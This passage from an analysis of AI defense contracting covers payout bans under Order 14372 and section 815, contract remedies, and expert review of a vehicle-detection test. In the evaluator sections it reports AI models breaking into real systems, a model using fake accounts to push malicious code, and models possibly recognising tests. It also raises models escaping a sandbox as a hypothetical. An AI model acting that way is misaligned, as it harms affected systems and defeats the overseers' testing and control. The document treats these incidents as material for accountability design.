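The order also gave the Secretary 60 days, until March 8, to take steps to put three new terms into future defense contracts, including renewals:

- The contractor may not buy back stock or make distributions during a period of underperformance, noncompliance with the contract, or insufficient priority, investment or speed.
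- Executives' bonuses depend on on-time delivery, increased production and investment, and no longer on short-term financial measures such as free cash flow.
- After an adverse finding, the Secretary may freeze executives' base salaries, apart from inflation, while examining whether their bonuses meet these rules.

These terms apply more broadly than the identification procedure, which covers only critical weapons and supplies. If the Army's vehicle-finding model failed its acceptance test, the vendor would be out of compliance with its contract, which is one of the listed grounds.

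The order defines none of its key terms. A model that finds 98 percent of vehicles when the contract requires 99 percent might count as underperforming, or the shortfall might be too small to matter. A cloud company that sells the Army email may or may not be a "defense contractor". *Defense contractors face ban on stock buybacks and dividends*, by lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte, adds that the order's effect on partnership distributions and payments related to employee stock ownership plans is unclear. The Secretary would settle such questions case by case, with far more discretion than a contracting officer has over a failed test.

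### Signs of an effect

The order directs officials, so a vendor has not promised to limit its payouts unless its own contract includes that term. But according to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*, the order has effectively limited some buybacks by large contractors. It could do so without a contract clause or a finding of underperformance, because a board has reason to postpone a buyback while the Secretary decides which contractors to identify.

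*Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends*, from the law firm Mayer Brown (July 2026), discusses the order but does not mention a standard clause, a named contractor or a new securities rule. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the piece is mainly about a bill and the Secretary can notify a contractor privately.

The securities rule, Rule 10b-18 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, protects a company from certain charges of manipulating its share price if its buybacks stay within limits on timing, price, volume and method. The order told the commission's chairman only to consider withdrawing this safe harbor from contractors that the Secretary identifies. Without it, those contractors could still buy back stock, but at greater legal risk.

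### Section 815 of the Senate bill

In March, the *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting Act of 2026* (Warren and Hawley, 2026) proposed turning much of the order into law for the largest contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put a different version into its annual defense policy bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Starting June 15, 2027, section 815 of that bill would bar the Pentagon from signing a procurement contract with any company that refused to give up buybacks of listed stock, dividends and other capital distributions. The section would expire on January 1, 2031.

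| | Order 14372 | Warren and Hawley's bill | Section 815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Defense contractors, undefined | Those with over $250 million from the Pentagon in any of the last three years | Every company that signs a procurement contract |
| When payouts must stop | During underperformance | From signing | From signing |
| Way out | Better performance | A waiver for meeting four performance measures at least 80 percent of the time | A waiver for an approved defense investment plan |
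| Pay | Bonuses linked to delivery, possible salary freeze | At most $5 million a year for any employee | No limit |

Section 815 has no minimum contract value, so the trade associations that oppose it include those of hotels, car-rental firms and truckers. It also does not state how long the promise lasts. Business Roundtable's *Multi-Association NDAA Section 815 Letter*, which more than 40 associations signed, treats the promise as lasting for the life of the contract.

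To get a waiver, a contractor must agree to spend money on increasing its defense capacity or capability. Factories, machine tools, training for defense manufacturing, stockpiles of materials and applied research for defense programs all count if the government does not reimburse them. An AI vendor could probably count the cost of adapting its model to a classified network, but not the cost of a data center for civilian customers. The bill sets no minimum investment, so the Secretary could in principle accept $1 million from a company that pays out billions to shareholders.

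If a contractor breaks its promise, or has a waiver and stops following its plan, the Pentagon notifies it in writing. The contractor then has 15 days to submit a remediation plan approved by its board. The contracting officer may suspend payment, revoke the waiver, end the contractor's eligibility for progress payments, or find it not responsible enough to win competitive contracts. The Secretary would also have to publish a yearly list of waivers and violators.

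Deluzio's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a ban on buybacks by certain contractors, but the bill that the House passed on July 22, by 216 votes to 212, does not limit buybacks or dividends, according to CHRO Association's *NDAA Buyback Fight Moves to the Senate*. In the Senate, a vote to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) attributes the Senate defeat to Democrats' opposition to the war in Iran, so the vote is weak evidence about support for section 815.

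In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging the House and Senate to drop Section 815 as they reconciled their bills, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's mid-November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the defense act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that Congress had not enacted a final version. The section was probably still a proposal in early December. Mayer Brown expected that it might survive in a narrower form, for example with a dollar threshold.

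### A penalty or a condition of doing business

The order and section 815 restrict the same payments but create different incentives. A vendor can avoid the restriction in the order's contract term by performing well, whereas section 815 bans the payments without a waiver, however well the vendor's model performs.

Suppose a year without buybacks would cost the Army's vendor the equivalent of $50 million, and extra testing would reduce the chance of an underperformance finding from 30 to 10 percent. The testing would be worth $10 million to the vendor under the order's term but nothing under section 815, because that section's ban applies regardless of the finding.

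Under Section 815, a contractor that has received a waiver can lose it by falling behind on priority, investment or production. But this performance is measured against the investment plan, so a vendor could build everything it promised and still supply an unreliable model.

The Senate Armed Services Committee presents the provision mainly as a way to increase investment. Its summary of the bill describes a requirement to submit an investment plan "or face restrictions on shareholder distributions". On this view, most contractors would avoid the threatened ban, and the Secretary's approval of plans would matter more than the ban itself. Warren and Hawley's version is closer to a performance condition because a contractor earns its waiver by meeting requirements for delivery, readiness, technical performance and pricing data.

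### Three AI vendors

The burden of a payout ban depends on how much a company pays its shareholders, which has little to do with how badly its model performs. To compare vendors, suppose that each could earn $10 million in profit from the Army's $100 million contract, that a finding of underperformance would last a year, and that every dollar of delayed payouts costs the company one cent, through a lower share price. Then

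expected cost of the clause = chance of a finding × yearly payouts × $0.01

| | Listed software company | Private laboratory | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividends and buybacks | $5 billion | None | $60 billion |
| Cost of a one-year ban | $50 million | None | $600 million |
| Chance of a finding that would wipe out the expected profit | 20% | No such level | 1.7% |

The clause would affect the listed software company, which might still accept it, depending heavily on the test. If failing a test led straight to a ban on dividends and buybacks, a model whose true reliability is 99.5 percent would trigger a ban 68 percent of the time under the 473-image test, and the company would refuse the contract. Under the 2,550-image test, the same model would trigger a ban 10 percent of the time, and the contract would be worth taking. The conglomerate would refuse in both cases. Because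 a ban is such a large consequence, it needs a more accurate trigger than withholding payment does.

The restriction on dividends and buybacks would not affect the private laboratory. Under the order's procedure, the Secretary could not identify it, however poor its model, because it has made no distribution. The pay terms might affect it more, although a salary freeze is a mild threat to executives who are paid mainly in shares. If the laboratory later listed its stock and began buying it back, the restriction would begin to affect it. The Business Roundtable warns in its letter that section 815 could discourage companies from going public for this reason.

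#### Employee share sales

Private companies often let employees sell some of their shares before a public listing. If outside investors buy the shares, the company spends nothing, so the sale is probably neither a buyback nor a distribution. If the laboratory buys them with its own cash, the answer depends on the text:

- Under the order's term, the purchase looks like a prohibited buyback, because the order does not limit the word to listed stock.
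- Section 815's buyback ban covers only stock listed on an exchange. Its ban on "any other capital distribution" has no such limit and might cover the purchase. The laboratory could reply that this reading would make the limit to listed stock pointless.
- Warren and Hawley count an employee's profits from selling securities toward the $5 million pay cap. A researcher who made $6 million from selling shares could put a covered laboratory in violation, even if an outside investor paid.

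The proposed cap would apply only to companies with more than $250 million a year in Pentagon revenue. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, with its $200 million ceiling, would not have met that threshold by itself.

#### Ways around the ban

The conglomerate could avoid most of section 815 by contracting through a subsidiary. The subsidiary would promise not to buy its parent's listed stock or pay dividends on its own shares, so it would have to keep its $10 million profit. As written, the section would not stop the parent from paying $60 billion to its shareholders. If the parent signed the contract itself, the section could restrict all of those payouts.

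Section 815 has two other gaps that matter for AI. Mayer Brown notes that it does not pass the restriction down to subcontractors, so it would not bind a laboratory that supplies its model only through Palantir. It also covers only contracts "for the procurement of goods or services". Prototype OTs are legally not such contracts, so a laboratory could probably hold a prototype agreement like the ones the Pentagon signed in 2025 without giving up any dividends or buybacks.

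### Whether the money would reach the product

Supporters say contractors have neglected investment. The sponsor of one House amendment, quoted in Semafor's *Debatable*, argues that they have cut capital spending and research while increasing buybacks and dividends. Opponents reply that companies generally buy back stock only after funding their investments. Both sides can be right, because a company may fund every project it considers profitable and still build less capacity than the military wants. For example, a missile factory that is half empty in peacetime is a poor investment for shareholders, but the country may benefit from having the spare capacity.

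But a company barred from making payouts does not have to spend the cash on a factory; it could save it, repay debt or buy a competitor. The investment waiver in section 815 addresses this weakness better than the order's contract term, because the company has to spend money on defense before it can resume paying shareholders.

The committee also seems wary of giving the Secretary direct control over investment. Section 813 of the same bill would bar ten groups of munitions contracts from including clauses that let the Secretary direct a contractor's capital spending or research as a penalty for delay. It would also generally bar officials from changing the terms of those contracts to relieve a contractor that is performing badly. A similar rule for the F-35 contracts could have stopped the program office from moving Lockheed's unearned fees to other work.

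The link between payouts and performance is even weaker for AI. Cash may help a vendor that lacks the servers to meet demand, but a vendor whose model mistakes buses for missile launchers needs better data and more testing, which may cost a tiny fraction of what it spends on buybacks. In that case, the ban works only by giving the company an incentive to fix the problem.

Opponents also warn of harm to ordinary investors. The Business Roundtable letter cites 76 million American households in the stock market and a study finding that buybacks saved retail investors up to $4.2 billion over 17 years. Spread over those households, that is about $3 a year each. The concern is stronger for dividends, since some retirees live on them, but temporarily banning one failing contractor from paying them would affect few people's income. A ban covering every company that sells to the Pentagon could affect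 many, since 81 percent of S&P 500 companies pay dividends.

### Legal authority, boards and new entrants

The order's opening ban is legally doubtful because no vendor has agreed to it and the order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". The contract term has a stronger legal basis, although it fits poorly with FAR Part 12's preference for customary commercial terms. If Congress enacted section 815, officials would have clear statutory authority, but they would need a waiver to offer a company a contract on other terms.

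The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that companies might have to leave the defense market to meet their duties to shareholders. This argument is persuasive for the conglomerate, whose board could hardly justify suspending $60 billion in payouts to earn $10 million in profit. It is weaker for a company that depends on defense work and faces only a temporary restriction. Boards usually have wide discretion over dividends, and lenders often restrict payouts when a borrower misses its financial targets. A board can reasonably accept a similar term from its largest customer.

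Partnerships have a stronger objection because their owners usually owe tax on the firm's profits whether or not they receive any cash, so a ban could leave them without money from the firm to pay it. Some employee stock ownership plans also use dividends to repay the loans that bought their shares. Drafters could exempt payments for either purpose without weakening the clause much.

The associations also object that procurement should depend on a company's ability to perform, and that later governments could use similar terms for unrelated goals. This is a fair objection to section 815, because the ban applies regardless of the contractor's record, but it does not apply to a restriction that starts when a contractor fails a test and ends when it passes one.

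Finally, opponents argue that the restrictions would drive away the commercial technology companies that the Pentagon has spent years trying to attract. The Business Software Alliance and TechNet, which represent software and technology firms, signed the letter. The restrictions would have little effect on start-ups that pay no dividends, and Warren and Hawley's revenue threshold would exempt many larger firms. The companies most likely to leave are profitable listed ones with small defense businesses, including several of the firms able to supply frontier models.

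### Wording that would cover reliability and safety

Neither the order nor section 815 lists AI reliability or safety as a measure. The committee's bill contains testing requirements for autonomous weapons and AI, but section 815 does not refer to them. Warren and Hawley come closest with their measure of technical performance, which a contractor must have "demonstrated" at least 80 percent of the time. That threshold may be tolerable for delivery dates, but if applied to safety tests, it would excuse a vendor when one in five of its models broke out of its sandbox.

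The order's pay terms could make safety worse. If executives earn bonuses for on-time delivery and increased production, they have a reason to release a model on schedule instead of testing it for another month. This is Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, with delivery as the measured task and caution as the unmeasured one. Bonus terms for an AI vendor should therefore also depend on passing the contract's reliability and safety tests.

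For the Army's model, a definition of underperformance could read:

> A period of underperformance begins when the contracting officer confirms in writing that the approved version has failed the reliability test or the safety test in this contract, and that the vendor has not passed a retest within 60 days. It ends on the day a changed version passes.

The contract could also limit how much the vendor must hold back, for example to payouts equal to the $100 million contract price. If holding back a dollar for a year costs one cent, the listed company and the conglomerate would each lose $1 million, which either could accept. The limited restriction would still not affect the private laboratory, so the Army would need a withhold for that vendor.

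Section 815 would need a different change because its ban does not depend on performance. Congress could make passing the contract's tests a condition of the waiver, and count unreimbursed safety testing as a qualifying investment.

Any of these versions should, like the safety pause, protect a vendor that reports its own defects. A defect that the vendor reports promptly and fixes within the cure period should not start a period of underperformance.

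## Who decides that a vendor has underperformed

Suppose the Army's vehicle-finding model misses four vehicles in the 473-image test, which allows one miss. Any competent tester can count the misses, but the count alone doesn't establish that the vendor broke its contract, because the Army may have mislabeled an image or supplied a faulty camera. If the vendor is in breach, someone still has to choose a remedy, such as withholding payment, accepting the model at a lower price, ordering a retest or ending the contract.

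These decisions are better kept separate because each requires different knowledge. Counting misses requires skill in testing, finding a breach requires a close reading of the contract, and choosing a remedy requires a sense of how badly the troops need the model. Officials often merge all three when they say "the model failed".

### Seven possible deciders

| Decider | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Answers to |
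|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Best on the model | Everything about the model, little about its use | None | Days | Its owners, and courts if it lies |
| Program office | The mission | Everything on the Army's side | Weak | Days | Its own service |
| Contract administrators, who inspect work and review invoices | Quality control and payment | The vendor's sites and records | Moderate | Weeks | The Pentagon |
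| Independent military testers | Testing | What the contract secures | Strong | Weeks to months | Service leaders and Congress |
| Contracting officer | The contract | What the others pass on | Moderate | Often 60 days or more | Boards and courts |
| Outside evaluator | Frontier models | What the vendor grants | Depends on who pays and who can end the work | Weeks to months | Mostly its reputation |
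| Secretary of War | Broad military needs | Anything the department holds | Weak against political pressure | Days, if necessary | The president and Congress |

A vendor can miscount its own failures even when it is trying to be open. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and the company noticed the omission only while assembling material for an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A contract that relies on a vendor to report its own failures should therefore specify which records the vendor must search.

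The Secretary, at the other extreme, has great power and little detailed knowledge. Order 14372, on dividends and buybacks, lets the Secretary decide which contractors are underperforming. Hastings, Soehner and Kozlowski (2026), in *Open Questions After Defense Contractor Executive Order*, note that the Secretary could find production too slow even when a contractor is meeting its contract. A vendor could therefore pass every test the Army set and still be "underperforming". If the Secretary reasonably decides that the country needs more missiles than it ordered, that is a reason to change the contract, but the vendor hasn't failed to perform the existing one.

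### When the judge needs the system

The program office has the most awkward position because its schedule, budget and reputation depend on getting the model to soldiers. A failed test therefore hurts the office as well as the vendor. The F-35 office, for example, repeatedly adjusted Lockheed's readiness scores in ways that raised the company's fees. This conflict of interest can also hurt the vendor, because the office probably wrote the requirement and chose the camera, and blaming the model is easier than admitting that either was a mistake.

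Still, the program office's need for the model is a good reason to choose a mild remedy. If the model finds 98 percent of vehicles and the troops have nothing better, the Army can accept it at a lower price. If the office persuades the testers to report 99 percent, the troops get the same model, but the Army pays full price and analysts trust it too much. The office should therefore have a say in the remedy but no influence over the test results.

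### Claim, decision and appeal

Under a FAR contract, a vendor that disagrees must follow the Contract Disputes Act. It submits a claim to the contracting officer, such as one for the $15 million the Army is withholding until the model passes. For a sum that large, the vendor must certify that it believes the government owes the amount. ACUS's *Contract Disputes Act*, an overview from a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains that Congress added this step to discourage inflated claims. The officer has 60 days to issue a final decision or set a date for one. If the officer misses the date, the vendor may treat the claim as denied.

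The Army's own claims need a final decision too, according to the Justice Department. If the Army has already paid the $15 million and wants it back, the officer has to issue a decision that the vendor can appeal.

The U.S. Code's *Contractor's right of appeal from decision by contracting officer* (2023) gives the vendor 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, normally the Armed Services Board for an Army contract. The vendor can instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months, but it usually cannot switch after choosing. The board's judges specialize in contract disputes. Only the court can hear fraud counterclaims from the government, so a vendor worried that its invoices or model cards could prompt one has a reason to prefer the board. Either side can appeal the resulting decision to the Federal Circuit.

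Both the board and the court decide the case afresh, as they do with default terminations, and vendors often win at least in part. In fiscal year 2025, contractors got at least some relief in 67 percent of the cases that the Armed Services Board decided on the merits, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from Armed Services Board's FY 2025 Report*. Pillsbury put the figure at 46 percent a year earlier. These rates don't show how often contracting officers are wrong, because vendors appeal only some decisions and many appeals end without a ruling. The board decided 140 of the 399 cases it closed in 2025 on the merits, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASBCA's FY 2025 Report* (2025).

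The board's caseload also gives a rough idea of how long an appeal takes. It had 784 active cases in October 2024, and Covington (2025) counts 371 new or reinstated appeals over the following year, which would leave 756 at the end. The average over the year is 770, so

average duration ≈ cases pending / cases closed per year = 770 / 399 ≈ 1.9 years

That average includes settlements and dismissals, and cases that go to a ruling probably take longer. If the Army's vendor released a version every seven weeks, about the gap between the published test results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, an appeal over version 8 would end around the time of version 22. The ruling would settle who gets the $15 million, but the Army would learn almost nothing about the model it was then using. Nobody could rerun the test unless someone had kept version 8, so the contract should require the vendor to deposit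 a copy of each tested version with the testers.

The Act has a faster procedure, which aims for a decision within 180 days. The U.S. Code's *Agency boards of contract appeals* limits this procedure to disputes of $100,000 or less and allows only the vendor to choose it.

### Decisions that get more deference

Not every decision gets a fresh look. The more discretion a contract gives an official, the less a board or court will second-guess the result:

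| Decision | What a judge usually asks |
|---|---|
| Whether the model passed a stated test, and what payment follows | What the right answer is on all the evidence |
| How large an award fee to pay | Whether the official acted arbitrarily or capriciously |
| Whether to renew, or to terminate for convenience | Whether officials acted in bad faith |

The standard for reviewing award fees comes from Burnside-Ott v. Dalton (1997), in which the Federal Circuit let a Navy contractor challenge its fee but limited the review to abuse of discretion. A phrase like "as determined by the contracting officer" therefore deserves a vendor's attention. If the Army releases $15 million when the model has missed at most one vehicle, a judge can count the misses. But if the payment depends on whether an official is satisfied with the model's reliability, the judge may uphold any refusal that has a sensible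 reason.

The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover other transaction agreements (OTs), so the level of review depends largely on what the parties agree to. They might send a dispute to a senior official and make that person's decision final. That is fast, but the official may supervise the program that needs the model. They could instead copy the Act's procedures or give the technical questions to experts. If the agreement has no disputes clause, the vendor can probably sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, though the legal basis for that suit is less certain than for an appeal under the Act.

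### What an outside evaluator can establish

Few judges or contracting officers have tested a frontier model. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in the fall of that year. Its reviews are a good guide to how much an outsider can establish with different levels of access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, but acknowledged that the company's models might recognize tests more often than it believed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that argument using only the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently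 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An evaluator who sees only the evidence a vendor presents can check whether the vendor's conclusion follows from it, but not whether the evidence is complete. In a contract dispute, such a review could support a finding that the vendor has not shown its model to be safe, but not a finding that the model is unsafe. The review could therefore trigger a contractual remedy only if the contract made the vendor responsible for proving safety.

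METR had much more access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

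Even so, the evaluators did not produce a number that a contracting officer could enforce. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a contract had set a limit of 2, eleven weeks inside the company would not have settled whether the vendor had exceeded it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders could not check the work either.

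METR's independence is also disputed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the longer study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant, and only such authority as Anthropic could revoke. The Army could fix the last problem by appointing and paying the evaluator itself and making access a contractual duty. The social ties would be harder to address because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly know one another.

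In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more fundamentally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators can disagree even when they have seen similar behavior. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell when someone is testing them. An evaluator's general verdict on a model's safety would therefore make a poor contractual trigger.

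### Dividing the fault

The break-ins Anthropic disclosed, which happened in an outside partner's exercises, are a good example of shared fault. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfigured internet connection "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint about the letter, and Anthropic later walked the letter back. In its own assessment, the company judged the behavior misaligned. Either a closed connection or a more cautious model would have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to argue about whether the connection or the model was the real cause.

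A contract can avoid that argument by giving each party a specification and holding it responsible for departing from it. For the Army's model, testers could take each missed vehicle and change one thing at a time:

| Check on a missed vehicle | What the testers may find | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh analysts label the image | There was no vehicle in it | The Army, for its data |
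| Restore the approved settings | The model now finds the vehicle | The Army, if its operator changed them |
| Send the camera's original file straight to the model | The model now finds the vehicle | The integrator, if its software altered the image beyond the agreed limits |
| Run the previous approved version | The old version finds the vehicle | The vendor, for its update |
| None of these helps | The base model cannot do the task | The vendor |

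If one prime contractor supplies both the model and the software around it, the Army only has to separate its own mistakes from the contractor's. The contractor can then argue with the model's developer about which of them was responsible. If the Army buys the model and the software separately, each supplier will blame the other, and the Army will have to prove which one is at fault.

Errors in the government's data can cause even a perfect model to fail. Suppose the Army's labelers mark a vehicle that isn't there in one of every 200 images. A perfect model would find nothing in those images, and the testers would count each one as a miss. The model would fail the 473-image test about 68 percent of the time. The Army should have a second team check the labels before the test, when nobody yet knows which labels will affect the result.

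### One disputed result

If $15 million depended on the result, the Army could handle the four missed vehicles through expert review. Before the test, the Army and the vendor would agree on the protocol and put three experts on call. Each side would choose one, and those two would choose the third. The contract would release the money if the count of misses "after expert review" was no more than one.

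**Day 3.** The Army's independent testers report four misses, with the images, settings and model version. They give no opinion on breach or payment.

On day 10, the vendor accepts one miss and disputes three. It argues that the first disputed image shows a wreck, which the contract excludes, that the integrator's software compressed the second too heavily, and that the truck in the third is too well hidden under a bridge to count.

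By day 24, the experts have reviewed the three images, mixed in with 17 others, without knowing the model's answers. They exclude the wreck and the compressed image. The third image still counts as a miss because they find that the truck in it is at least half visible, as the protocol requires. The model therefore has two misses and fails.

On day 30, the contracting officer finds that the vendor has not met the requirement and has no excuse for the remaining misses. The program office explains that troops need the model now. The officer keeps the $15 million, lets the Army use the model in open country, and gives the vendor 60 days to submit a changed version.

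If the experts had also excluded the truck under the bridge, the model would have had one miss in 470 images. The testers would then have run three fresh images, and the vendor would have needed to find the vehicle in all of them.

The experts work without seeing the model's answers because a vendor will dispute its misses but not its lucky successes. If the vendor could persuade the experts to excuse one genuine miss in every test, a model with a true reliability of 99 percent would pass about 15 percent of the time instead of 5. With two misses excused, it would pass about 30 percent of the time.

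The vendor could still file a claim and appeal. But because the contract makes payment depend on the experts' count, a board would probably ask whether the experts had followed the protocol and be less inclined to redo the count itself. No published decision seems to have addressed such a clause for an AI model.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Hiring three experts at $3,000 a day for ten days would cost $90,000, or 0.6 percent of the withhold. That would be out of proportion for a $200,000 order, where the parties should accept the testers' count instead. An inquiry as deep as METR's would take eleven weeks, and releases are seven weeks apart, so the Army could perhaps commission one a year but not one for every version.

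Secrecy is harder to deal with, because few people will have both the clearance to see the Army's images and the vendor's trust to examine its model. METR's terms offer a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended on them. METR has also published the original and updated versions of an earlier review, with an account of the differences. The Army's experts could make similar disclosures in a classified annex.

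A commander who thinks the model is dangerous can switch it off on the first day, before anyone decides who is at fault. The 30 days are for settling financial responsibility, so the objection about delay rests partly on confusing that process with shutting the model down. Meeting that timeline also requires testers, whose availability is doubtful after the Pentagon's staff cuts.

British construction law handles payment disputes similarly. An adjudicator normally decides within 28 days, and the losing side must comply at once, even if it plans to go to court. The Army's contract could likewise base payment on the experts' count. If the board ruled for the vendor 1.9 years later, the Army would owe the $15 million plus about $1.1 million in interest at 4 percent.
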